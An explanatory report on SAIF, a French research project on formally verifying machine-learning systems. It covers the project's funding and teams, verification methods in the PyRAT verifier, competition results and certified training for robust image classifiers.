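# SAIF: the French research project on safe AI through formal methods

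## What SAIF is, who takes part and what it set out to do

SAIF (Safe AI through Formal methods) is a publicly funded French research project that adapts mathematical methods for proving software correct so that they can be used on machine-learning systems. Caterina Urban of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, coordinates it with Zakaria Chihani of CEA-List, the digital-technology institute of France's atomic and alternative energy commission (CEA). The project is unrelated to Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of security guidelines with the same acronym.

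Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating precisely what a system must do, in a specification, and proving that it does so. Verification means proving that the system meets its specification for every input covered, or finding an input for which it does not. Testing is weaker because a tester tries only some inputs and has to assume that the others behave alike. Formal methods have long been used in software where failure has serious consequences, and a growing number of standards require them for safety-critical code, according to SAIF's *[S]afe [AI] through [F]ormal Methods*, the project's public statement of its aims.

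Neural networks fit badly into this tradition. A training procedure adjusts a network's numerical parameters until it does well on a large collection of examples, so nobody writes the network line by line or has to write down the requirement it should meet. SAIF aims to rework formal methods so that they still give guarantees for these systems.

### Funding and selection

France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan, funds SAIF. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the national research funding agency, distributes the grants as one of the plan's four operators. The scientific direction comes from PEPR IA, the national priority research programme on AI, which the CEA, Inria and the CNRS (the national centre for scientific research) lead together. In 2023 the ANR was financing 47 such programmes (PEPRs), worth nearly €3 billion in all.

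In CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024), the three organisations announced €73 million over six years for PEPR IA. The programme runs from 2023 to 2029, according to CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*. CNRS (2024) reported that about €43 million was for the programme's nine initial projects, including SAIF, about €12 million for chairs meant to attract researchers to France, and roughly the same amount for later calls for projects. SAIF's grant has the reference ANR-23-PEIA-0006. Dividing €43 million by nine would not give its size, since the consortia don't have to receive equal shares.

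The programme came out of the second phase of France's AI strategy, which the government launched in November 2021 with a planned budget of €2.22 billion. According to CNRS's *Plan IA* (2022), half of that was for training people, 40% for innovation and economic measures, and 10% for research and its transfer to industry.

The nine projects came out of a national consultation rather than an open competition, which matters for judging them. According to *PEPR IA*, an account by LISN, a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay, a mission letter gave the CEA, CNRS and Inria two months to set up a programme. Their three representatives ran what LISN calls an express national consultation and received 252 responses. With a committee of five experts, they reduced these to nine topics, each with enough French teams behind it. Nine consortia then wrote short proposals and submitted them to the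 ANR in mid-March 2022. Independent experts approved the proposals early that summer, and the ANR did so in the autumn. The consortia submitted long versions in March and April 2023, and all nine projects had their contracts that autumn.

(LISN dates the mission letter to 14 December 2022, which cannot be right if the proposals reached the ANR nine months before. The year must be 2021. In February 2022 CNRS was expecting to hand in the programme's file on the 14th of that month, two months to the day after 14 December 2021.)

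SAIF is a targeted project, one that the programme's leaders set up at the start. According to LISN, the reviewers had nine proposals for nine topics, so they had to decide whether each was good enough, not rank it against rivals. PEPR IA has since held ordinary competitions as well. For example, *Appel à projets* (2025) lists eight projects on the mathematics of deep learning that ANR proposed to fund after an open call.

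SAIF belongs to the programme's theme of trustworthy and distributed AI, and its assigned subject is formal verification and design for validation. The most similar project is FOUNDRY, which seeks a new theory of robustness against attacks, corrupted data and changing conditions. Both projects deal with networks that fail when their inputs change slightly, but SAIF is distinctive in requiring proof about a particular trained system.

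### The teams

SAIF held its kick-off meeting on 23 November 2023, four months before the official launch of the programme that funds it. A scientific day followed on 21 January 2025, and on 20 and 21 April 2026 the members met at CEA-List for the SAIF Days, which included a half-hour progress meeting with the ANR. Seven teams were members at kick-off. Their talks at the two later meetings, which SAIF's *Scientific meeting 2025* (2025) and SAIF (2026) list, give a fair idea of what each one brings:

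- ANTIQUE, at Inria Paris, is Urban's team. Its speciality is abstract interpretation: computing a set guaranteed to contain every behaviour of a system, and checking the property on that set.
- LSL, at CEA-List, is Chihani's laboratory and the main toolmaker. It develops the verifier PyRAT and CAISAR, a platform that gives access to several verifiers at once.
- LIX, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, works on quantitative verification, where the answer is a bound on how probable a failure is, and on reachability, the question of which states a system can ever get into.
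- LaBRI, at the University of Bordeaux, studies programmatic reinforcement learning. The learner there produces a short program as its strategy, which a person can read, where the usual product is a neural network.
- LMF, at Université Paris-Saclay, brings automata theory and the analysis of systems whose parts exchange messages. Benedikt Bollig's talk in 2026 applied this to agents built on language models.
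- SuMo, at Inria Rennes, also comes from the automata side. Eric Fabre spoke in 2025 about experiments with "soft automata".
- TAU, at Inria Saclay, is a machine-learning group, the odd one out among specialists in logic and program analysis. Guillaume Charpiat attended for TAU in January 2025, but neither programme has a talk from the team, and nobody from it appears among the participants of April 2026.

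Some of these groups supervise doctoral students together. *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, Chihani's slides on the CEA's part in SAIF, lists one thesis supervised jointly with Urban, on verification, robustness and explanation, and another in preparation with LMF, on automata and abstract interpretation. The programme's leaders wanted such links, and expected the nine projects to hire more than 150 doctoral students, with two teams from the same project supervising over half of them.

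### Three objectives and five work packages

At the kick-off, the coordinators set out three objectives and the obstacles to each. The slides from that meeting, SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023), begin with specification. The standard example is the question "what is a human in an image?" A car's braking system depends on an answer, but no one can write it as a formula over pixels. Specification is harder still because developers build learned systems from large sets of examples, without a structured requirements document to start from. Networks are also monolithic, so engineers can rarely split one into components and specify each, as they can with an ordinary program.

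The second objective is validation for a wider range of properties and systems than existing methods could handle. The obstacles are the size and variety of these systems. SAIF referred to models with hundreds of millions of parameters, which was already modest in 2023. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion. Verification methods usually depend on the operations inside a network, so a new architecture can require new mathematics. The project aimed to cover recurrent networks, which process sequences, and graph neural networks, which process data about linked objects. It also aimed to extend validation beyond images to time series and spectrometry.

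The third objective is design, which means trying to build a network that is easier to verify when a finished one is too hard. Design faces the same obstacles as specification, and SAIF added two more. Learned systems are statistical and uncertain, and they are also opaque, so a bias or danger in one can go unnoticed.

The project's work packages differ slightly from its objectives. Two packages cover validation, one for different kinds of system and the other for different kinds of property, and a separate package covers explanation. Two or three teams lead each package, and every team except TAU leads at least one.

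| Work package | Subject | Tasks with CEA-List participation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specifying systems based on machine learning | Principled generation of synthetic data |
| 2 | Verifying heterogeneous systems | A common, modular verification framework; recurrent, graph, transformer and quantized networks |
| 3 | Verifying heterogeneous properties | "Generator-based" properties |
| 4 | Designing systems based on machine learning | Monitoring and fail-safe procedures; certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove afterwards |
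| 5 | Explainability-aware formal methods | Links between verification and explanation; case-based reasoning |

### What a proof about a network claims

Most of the project's results concern neural networks, and a few definitions recur in all of them. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple function. In many networks that function is the ReLU, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (One of the more exotic tools on SAIF's list, tropical algebra, suits it well. In that arithmetic taking a maximum plays the part of addition, and addition plays the part of multiplication.)

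A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns yes or no. Abstract interpretation is sound but not complete. Chihani describes its principle as a conservative over-approximation. The tool computes a set that contains everything the network can do, and probably some things it cannot. If the property holds throughout this set, it holds for the network. If it fails somewhere in the set, the failure may lie in a part that the network never reaches, so the tool has to return "unknown".

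Completeness is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, and once we fix which neurons do which, the whole network reduces to a linear function that standard solvers can check. But 50 neurons that could go either way give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and realistic networks have many more neurons than that, so verifiers trade precision against time.

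The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. Take a network whose decision on an input x is f(x), a particular input a, and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at a if

‖x − a‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(a), for every input x.

This means the decision stays the same for every input within distance ε of a. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can then change by up to 0.1 independently of the others. With 256 levels of brightness, this allows well over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different images. A proof covers all of these images, which are far too many to test one by one.

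Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids the specification problem. Nobody has to define what a human looks like in an image, only require that the network's answer stay the same when the pixels barely change. But the property does not require the answer to be right. A network can robustly mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, and one that gives the same answer to every input is robust everywhere. A proof for one image also does not cover the next, which needs its own proof. Nor does it cover changes that look trivial to a person but alter many pixels by a large amount, such as a small rotation or a passing cloud, unless someone writes them into the property. Someone also has to choose ε, the limit on how much the pixels may change. If it is too small, the guarantee hardly matters, and if it is too large, the property covers images that show something else, for which the answer should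 change.

### How to read the publication list

SAIF's *Publications* (2025), a web page that takes its entries automatically from the French open archive HAL, listed 32 documents in April 2026: 21 conference papers, 5 journal articles, 3 preprints, a doctoral thesis, a seminar report and one item filed under proceedings. That is a respectable output for two and a half years, but it is a poor measure of progress on the three objectives. Judging by their titles, about a dozen of the 32 deal with verifying learned models, training them so that verification succeeds, or explaining their decisions. Eight more concern the analysis of ordinary programs and the theory behind it, and some of these may well contribute to the work on networks. Another five are about planning, reinforcement learning and program synthesis. The rest cover various other subjects, including a paper on permanent faults in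 asynchronous circuits and two on the analysis of personal narratives.

It is also hard to say which results exist because of SAIF. One listed paper appeared at a conference in December 2023 and another in January 2024, both within two months of the kick-off, so most of the work on them must have come before it. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, whose group is not part of the consortium, co-wrote two others. The software is older still. When Chihani presented the CEA's tasks, PyRAT was already taking part in the field's annual verification competition and CAISAR already ran several verifiers. The slides on the common framework include the line "we're not starting from nothing". A place on the list is good evidence that SAIF's members did the work during the project or shortly before it, but it does not establish that SAIF alone paid for the work or that it would not have happened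 otherwise.

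## Proving that a trained network meets a requirement

### Writing the requirement

Whether a requirement can be stated exactly depends mostly on what the network's inputs mean. The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, including their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) quotes the first of ten standard requirements: the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500 if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own flies at 1,145 or more.

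A program can check every term in that requirement. But the requirement caps only one of the five scores, so proving it does not guarantee that the pilot gets the "clear of conflict" advisory. Unlike most learned systems, ACAS Xu has networks that stand in for a lookup table engineers had already built. This allows a much stronger requirement, that the network's decision always agree with the table.

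Nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in the image" as a formula over pixels, an obstacle that SAIF's coordinators raised at the kick-off. Lemesle and colleagues suggest that simulators or image generators may one day help, but for now they use local robustness instead. In a 2026 advertisement for a PhD position, SAIF's researchers call the field's focus on input perturbations narrow. That seems fair, since most image benchmarks check only those.

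A requirement also has to be in a format the verifier can read. CAISAR, the CEA's open-source platform, lets the user write it once in WhyML, a language from program verification, and translates it for several verifiers. Many of these tools share a file format, VNN-LIB, which describes a counterexample by giving limits on the inputs and an output that would break the requirement. If no input fits the description, the requirement holds. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express a requirement about two runs of the same network, such as "a larger input must never give a smaller output". Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express such requirements and can also relate several networks to one another (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The format can now describe more than perturbations, but it still offers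 no way to specify what a pedestrian is.

### Computing bounds

The CEA has developed its verifier PyRAT since 2019. (The 2025 paper on it acknowledges several French and European grants, but not SAIF's.) PyRAT applies abstract interpretation layer by layer, pushing a whole set of inputs through the network at once. A toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show how this works:

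y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x)

If x is negative, the second term is zero and y = x + 2, which lies between 1 and 2. If x is positive, y = x + 2 − x = 2. The true range of y is therefore [1, 2]. A network with thousands of neurons has too many cases to check this way, so the verifier approximates.

The approximation that needs the least computation gives each quantity an interval. Here x + 2 lies in [1, 3], and so does its ReLU, while ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. To bound the difference, the tool subtracts the largest second term from the smallest first term, and the smallest second term from the largest first term, which gives [0, 3]. This interval is too loose to prove even that y ≥ 0.5. Its lower end would require x to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second, but intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same x.

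Zonotopes do keep one. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each free to take any value from −1 to 1. Two quantities that share a symbol move together. In the example x = ε₁, and the first term is exactly 2 + ε₁, because x + 2 is never negative. The second ReLU can go either way, so PyRAT replaces it with a sloping band that contains the true function. For an input between l < 0 and u > 0, the band is

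a·x + b/2 + (b/2)·ε₂, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −u·l/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, both a and b are 1/2, and the subtraction gives

y = (2 + ε₁) − (0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂) = 1.75 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂.

So y lies in [1, 2.5]. This proves y ≥ 0.5 but leaves y ≤ 2.2 undecided, even though y ≤ 2.2 is true. The interval is wider than necessary because the band allows ReLU(x) to be as low as 0.5 at x = 1, where its actual value is 1.

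Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the excess. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0 and y = 2 + x, which is at most 2. On the right half, ReLU(x) is x, the two copies of x cancel, and y = 2. The same split helps intervals less, since they still give [1, 3] on the right half. Proving y ≤ 2.2 with intervals would require cutting that half into five pieces.

In *CAISAR* (2022), the paper on the platform, PyRAT's main representations were intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear functions. The 2025 version also has constrained zonotopes, which add the facts ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x to the band. In the example, the second fact gives y ≤ 2 without splitting. Computing a bound now requires solving an optimisation problem. PyRAT solves it in a form where every intermediate answer is a valid bound, so the result is still sound if it stops early, though less precise.

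### Rounding errors

All of this treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round their results. For x between 0 and 1, the toy network's output is exactly 2, so the requirement y ≥ 2 holds. In double-precision arithmetic, it fails at x = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the computer rounds x + 2 to 2, then subtracts x and gets 1.9999999999999998. The tiny error matters only when an output is very close to the limit, but a proof is supposed to cover those cases too.

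One of the two problems here is that rounding inside the verifier can make a computed bound slightly too tight. PyRAT's sound mode handles this by rounding each operation in the pessimistic direction, so that the computed range always contains the real-number result. This mode works only on a CPU, because PyRAT can't change the rounding mode on a graphics processor (GPU), and GPUs are most useful for large networks.

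The other problem is that the deployed network rounds its calculations, so it no longer computes the function that the proof is about. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms assume real arithmetic while the software that runs the network does not, and that results very close to a limit can depend on the details of execution. One way to narrow the gap is to verify the network in the number format it will run in. The CEA did this with Airbus for versions of ACAS Xu that store numbers as 8-bit integers. Integer arithmetic does not round as floating-point arithmetic does, and PyRAT modelled the few floating-point steps that remained. Airbus used the result to design a hybrid system that relies on the networks where PyRAT has verified their operating conditions.

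### When the answer is "unknown"

PyRAT looks for counterexamples before it computes any bounds, using random inputs and adversarial attacks, which search deliberately for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none and the bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem, analyses each part, and splits again wherever the answer is still "unknown". It can split the range of an input, as in the toy example, or split on a neuron, taking a ReLU's two cases in turn. Splitting on neurons makes PyRAT complete for ReLU networks.

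Lemesle and colleagues compared the options on ACAS Xu, allowing 116 seconds per requirement, and on an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters, allowing 100 seconds per image. The images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | ACAS Xu: proved / refuted, of 186 | CIFAR-100: proved / refuted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 / 13 | 0 / 12 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 / 13 | 8 / 12 |
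| The same, splitting inputs | 138 / 47 | 8 / 12 |
| The same, splitting ReLUs | 83 / 42 | 32 / 12 |

ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and splitting the ranges of those inputs settles every case but one. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 inputs, so halving the ranges of a few of them doesn't help. Splitting ReLUs works better on these images but still leaves 56 of the 100 undecided.

Giving a verifier more time may help only a little. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on a network for handwritten digits with only 500 ReLUs. This branch-and-bound verifier has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021. It proved 33% of the images robust with 10 seconds per image, and 40% with 2,000 seconds. Attacks showed that another tenth were not robust, so half remained undecided. For an image classifier with over 100,000 ReLUs, no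 images remained undecided, because its developers had trained it to be easy to verify, but it classified only 29% of images correctly.

The alternative to splitting is to hand the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input x between l and u and output r, four constraints and one variable a, either 0 or 1, are enough:

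r ≥ x, r ≥ 0, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces r to be x, so the encoding is exact. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe a triangle around the ReLU, the same one that constrained zonotopes use. Solvers solve this relaxed version quickly, but in the worst case each variable restricted to 0 or 1 doubles the work. PyRAT also has this kind of exact representation, and on the CIFAR-100 network it ran out of time on every image.

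Liao and colleagues' partial MILP encodes a few ReLUs exactly and relaxes the rest. It computes bounds for each neuron separately, layer by layer, so the solver gets thousands of small problems, many of them in parallel, instead of the few enormous ones in full MILP. If K ReLUs are exact, the worst-case complexity of each small problem grows with 2ᴷ rather than with 2 to the power of the total number of neurons.

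The precision then depends on choosing the right K. The method solves the fully relaxed problem once and compares the output the solver gave each ReLU with that ReLU's true output. The difference, weighted by its effect on the neuron in question, is the ReLU's score. A higher score means there is more to gain from making that ReLU exact. In the toy example, the score for the upper bound is zero because the solver maximizes y by making ReLU(x) as small as the triangle allows, which is its true value. Liao and colleagues prove that the score never underestimates what one ReLU can contribute on its own, so a ReLU that scores zero is safe to leave relaxed. In a test on one image, 4 ReLUs chosen this way gave the same precision as 24 chosen by an earlier rule.

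Their complete verifier runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then passes any undecided images to partial MILP. They tested it on six networks not trained for easy verification: five for handwritten digits, with 500 to 3,000 ReLUs, and one for colour photographs, with 16,634 ReLUs and over 2 million parameters. α,β-CROWN alone, with its 2,000-second limit, left 20% to 58% of images undecided and averaged 373 to 1,083 seconds per image, depending on the network. The combination left 8% to 15% undecided and averaged 46 to 417 seconds.

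That is a large gain, but the method brings back the rounding problem because it relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver. Lemesle and colleagues warn that such solvers are often unsound for real arithmetic. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that another verifier, Marabou, gave unsound answers because Gurobi had found no solution to problems where counterexamples should exist. It does not state what caused Gurobi's error.

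### Bounding the probability of a failure

When a requirement fails for only a few inputs, it is useful to know how likely those inputs are. In the toy network, y falls below 1.5 exactly when x is below −0.5. If we know only that this happens with a probability between 10% and 30%, the same bounds apply to the probability of failure. Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot of LIX extended zonotopes to carry such probability bounds through a network. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026), which SAIF partly funded, also allows for uncertainty about how the inputs depend on one another. The user gives a range of possible distributions for each input and a range of possible dependencies between them. The method divides the inputs into cells, bounds the probability of each cell and follows the cells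 through the layers. The final bounds hold for every distribution compatible with what the user supplied. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the method has not yet been implemented.

### How the verifiers compare

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, provides the best public evidence of how well these tools work. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

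PyRAT came third in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2023 and second in 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists it as third of seven in 2025. It came third of thirteen in 2026. In the main track that year, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%) and PyRAT solved 2,679 (79%). Excluding safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks that accounts for nearly a third of the cases, α,β-CROWN solved 91% and PyRAT 71%.

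Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT had been in development for seven years, so a long head start in engineering evidently now gives little advantage.

PyRAT finished ahead of NeuralSAT in 2026 because it gave no wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved almost as many cases and would have overtaken PyRAT without the penalties for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. However, a clean record is limited evidence of soundness, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases and α,β-CROWN in 123. Nobody can tell from the scores whether ACT was better or wrong, because the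 benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. SoundnessBench is a better test because it contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. PyRAT made no mistakes there either, but it answered only 21 of the 60 cases. PyRAT also ran on a machine with a GPU in 2026, after using CPU-only machines in the two previous years, so some of its latest proofs may lack the protection against rounding. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

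The benchmarks also give an idea of scale:

| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters per network | Inputs | Cases | Solved by PyRAT | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 70 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 119 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 110 | 177 |
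| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 15 | 18 |

Some cases in the last row let only a single pixel change, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny but still among the hardest networks for PyRAT, even though the benchmark's designers cut them down to two or three layers and let each pixel change by only 1/255. One reason is softmax, which transformers use to turn scores into weights that add up to one. It involves exponentials and division, so it does not break into straight pieces as a ReLU does. Sasha Cuau of the PyRAT team has worked on a tighter abstraction for it. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

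## Training and designing systems so that guarantees are possible

### What each kind of training costs

Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, as Liao and colleagues' tests showed, but the network usually becomes less accurate. How much accuracy it loses and what kind of robustness it gains depend on the training method.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives more weight to wrong answers. It gives the best accuracy on unaltered images, but small deliberate changes can easily make the network misclassify them. Adversarial training attacks each image by searching for a change of at most ε that raises the loss, then trains on the altered image. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs for all images within ε of the original, usually with intervals, and trains on the worst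 output those bounds permit.

The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the certified loss. The adversarial loss can be too low because an attack may miss the most damaging input, and the certified loss can be too high because intervals include outputs that the network never produces.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, compared adversarial and certified training on the same seven-layer network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. After adversarial training with a ten-step attack, the network correctly classified 77% of unaltered test images, and 40% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Interval bounds could not prove it robust on any of the images. After certified training with intervals alone, the two figures fell to 39% and 29%, but intervals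 proved robustness for nearly all of that 29%. Certified training therefore made proofs possible but roughly halved accuracy on unaltered images. Running a stronger verifier on the adversarially trained network would take too long to be practical, according to De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*.

### Mixing the two losses

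The toy network y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x) shows why training makes such a difference. For every x between −1 and 1, it gives the same output as the network y = 2 − ReLU(−x). Interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output within [0, 3] and the second's within [1, 2], the exact range, so we can use it to prove y ≥ 0.5 only for the second. Both networks have the same adversarial loss because their outputs are identical, but the loss computed from intervals is lower for the second.

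De Palma, Bunel and colleagues combine the two losses using a weight α between 0 and 1. They call a family of losses expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0, equals the certified loss at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. One example is a weighted average, which they call MTL-IBP (IBP is interval bound propagation):

L(α) = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

Another, Exp-IBP, multiplies the losses instead:

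L(α) = L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

For the toy networks, let m = y − 0.5 be the lead of the right class over a single wrong one. The usual classification loss is then ln(1 + e^(−m)). The attack finds the true worst case at x = −1, where m = 0.5, so L_adv is 0.47 for both networks. In the first network, the intervals allow m to be as low as −0.5, which makes L_IBP 0.97. In the second, L_IBP is also 0.47, so its combined loss is 0.47 at every α. The first network's loss is 0.47 at α = 0 and 0.97 at α = 1. At α = 0.5, it is 0.72 under MTL-IBP and 0.68 under Exp-IBP. A larger α therefore makes training favour networks whose interval bounds are tight.

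In the toy example, the network that is easier to verify is just as accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as α rose. With a branch-and-bound verifier, certified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust) sometimes rose with α and then fell. The best α was about 0.5 at ε = 8/255. At ε = 2/255, where branch and bound is more effective, MTL-IBP needed an α of only 0.001 to 0.01.

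The paper appeared at a conference in May 2024. The table gives the results with the highest certified accuracy from the new losses and from earlier work:

| Images and ε | New losses: unaltered / certified | Earlier work: unaltered / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.1% / 63.8% | 79.9% / 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.4% / 35.4% | 54.8% / 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 38.6% / 26.4% | 29.0% / 22.2% |
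| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 22.7% / 13.3% | 14.8% / 9.5% |

SortNet, the earlier method that did best in the second row, uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLUs. The gains on the two larger datasets are substantial, but much of the improvement seems to come from tuning. SABR, an older method that also fits the definition of an expressive loss, did about as well on those datasets once De Palma, Bunel and colleagues had tuned it carefully. Like others in the field, they tuned directly on the test images, which probably makes all these figures somewhat too high. They also found that, contrary to a common assumption, a training loss closer to the true worst case did not reliably produce a better network.

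These figures date from early 2024 and should not be read as the current state of the art. The gap between proven robustness and robustness observed under attack was then huge. The best adversarially trained networks withstood attacks on 57.7% of ImageNet images at ε = 4/255, a perturbation four times as large as in the table's last row. In their 2025 journal article, De Palma, Durand and colleagues still described the gap as wide and said it severely limited the use of certified training. Switching between existing methods may not help much, since Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that networks trained by different certified methods make some of the same mistakes.

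### Certified training as a defence against attacks

For many uses, resistance to the strongest known attacks is enough. De Palma and Durand, working with Chihani, Urban and François Terrier of CEA-List, asked whether certified training could also improve this resistance. They were motivated partly by training time. Each step of an attack requires another pass through the network, so training with a ten-step attack is slow. One-step attacks are faster but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network still withstands the one-step attack but its resistance to multi-step attacks drops to almost nothing.

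They first trained an 18-layer network with FGSM, the simplest one-step attack, for 30 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Its resistance collapsed about halfway through training at ε = 8/255 and by the third pass at ε = 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or a new method called ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both values of ε.

ForwAbs penalises a rough estimate of how wide the intervals become. It replaces every weight in the network with its absolute value, drops the ReLUs, and passes the width of the input range through what remains. In the toy networks, the input range has width 2 and all the weights have size 1. The first network has two paths from input to output, so the estimate is 4, and the second has one path, so the estimate is 2. The actual widths are 3 and 1. The estimate is looser than the intervals, but it requires one extra evaluation of the network, while computing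 the intervals requires two.

The main comparison used N-FGSM, a one-step attack with added noise that is less prone to collapse. ForwAbs and Exp-IBP used it as their attack. The table shows the percentage of test images that a seven-layer network classified correctly under AutoAttack after 160 passes through the training data.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
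|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM (one step) | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Five-step attack | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten-step attack | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Intervals alone | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |

On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, training on intervals alone, with no attack, gave better robustness than training with the ten-step attack. Its lead at 16/255 is within the margin of error. At 24/255, intervals also proved 16.6% of the images robust, almost all of the 16.7% that survived AutoAttack. But this network classified only 23.5% of unaltered images correctly, against 40% after ten-step training. The 16.7% is also modest, since giving the same answer every time would score 10%.

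Depth makes certified training harder because intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. Before training, the interval loss of the 18-layer network was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks, and training it on intervals alone did not work. Large interval losses affect Exp-IBP less than MTL-IBP because α is an exponent. With α = 0.02, a factor of 10¹⁰ in the interval loss multiplies the combined loss by only about 1.6. Even so, after the shorter training at ε = 24/255, Exp-IBP's accuracy under AutoAttack on this network was 13.7%, which was higher than training with the five-step attack (12.4%) but lower than training with the ten-step attack (15.8%).

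Certified training did not beat multi-step attacks on CIFAR-100 with any of the networks. On the 18-layer network, it prevented the collapse at large ε but greatly reduced average robustness at smaller ε. De Palma, Durand and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. ELLE, a rival method that keeps the network's behaviour close to linear around each example, did better on CIFAR-100 at every ε. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, N-FGSM never collapsed. ForwAbs brought a small improvement and Exp-IBP almost none, while MTL-IBP caused a collapse at ε = 12/255. The researchers left MTL-IBP out of the later experiments.

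### Systems that act over time

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. A requirement such as "never hit the wall" therefore applies to a whole sequence of decisions. In reinforcement learning, the system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and receiving rewards.

LaBRI studies programmatic reinforcement learning, in which the policy can be a short program, a decision tree or a Boolean formula. For example, a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart might push the cart right if the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is positive, and left otherwise. A verifier then has only two cases to consider, far fewer than in most neural networks. Proving that the pole stays up would still require a model of how the cart and pole move. A tree with thousands of tests, or with tests that each combine dozens of inputs, would also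 be hard to read.

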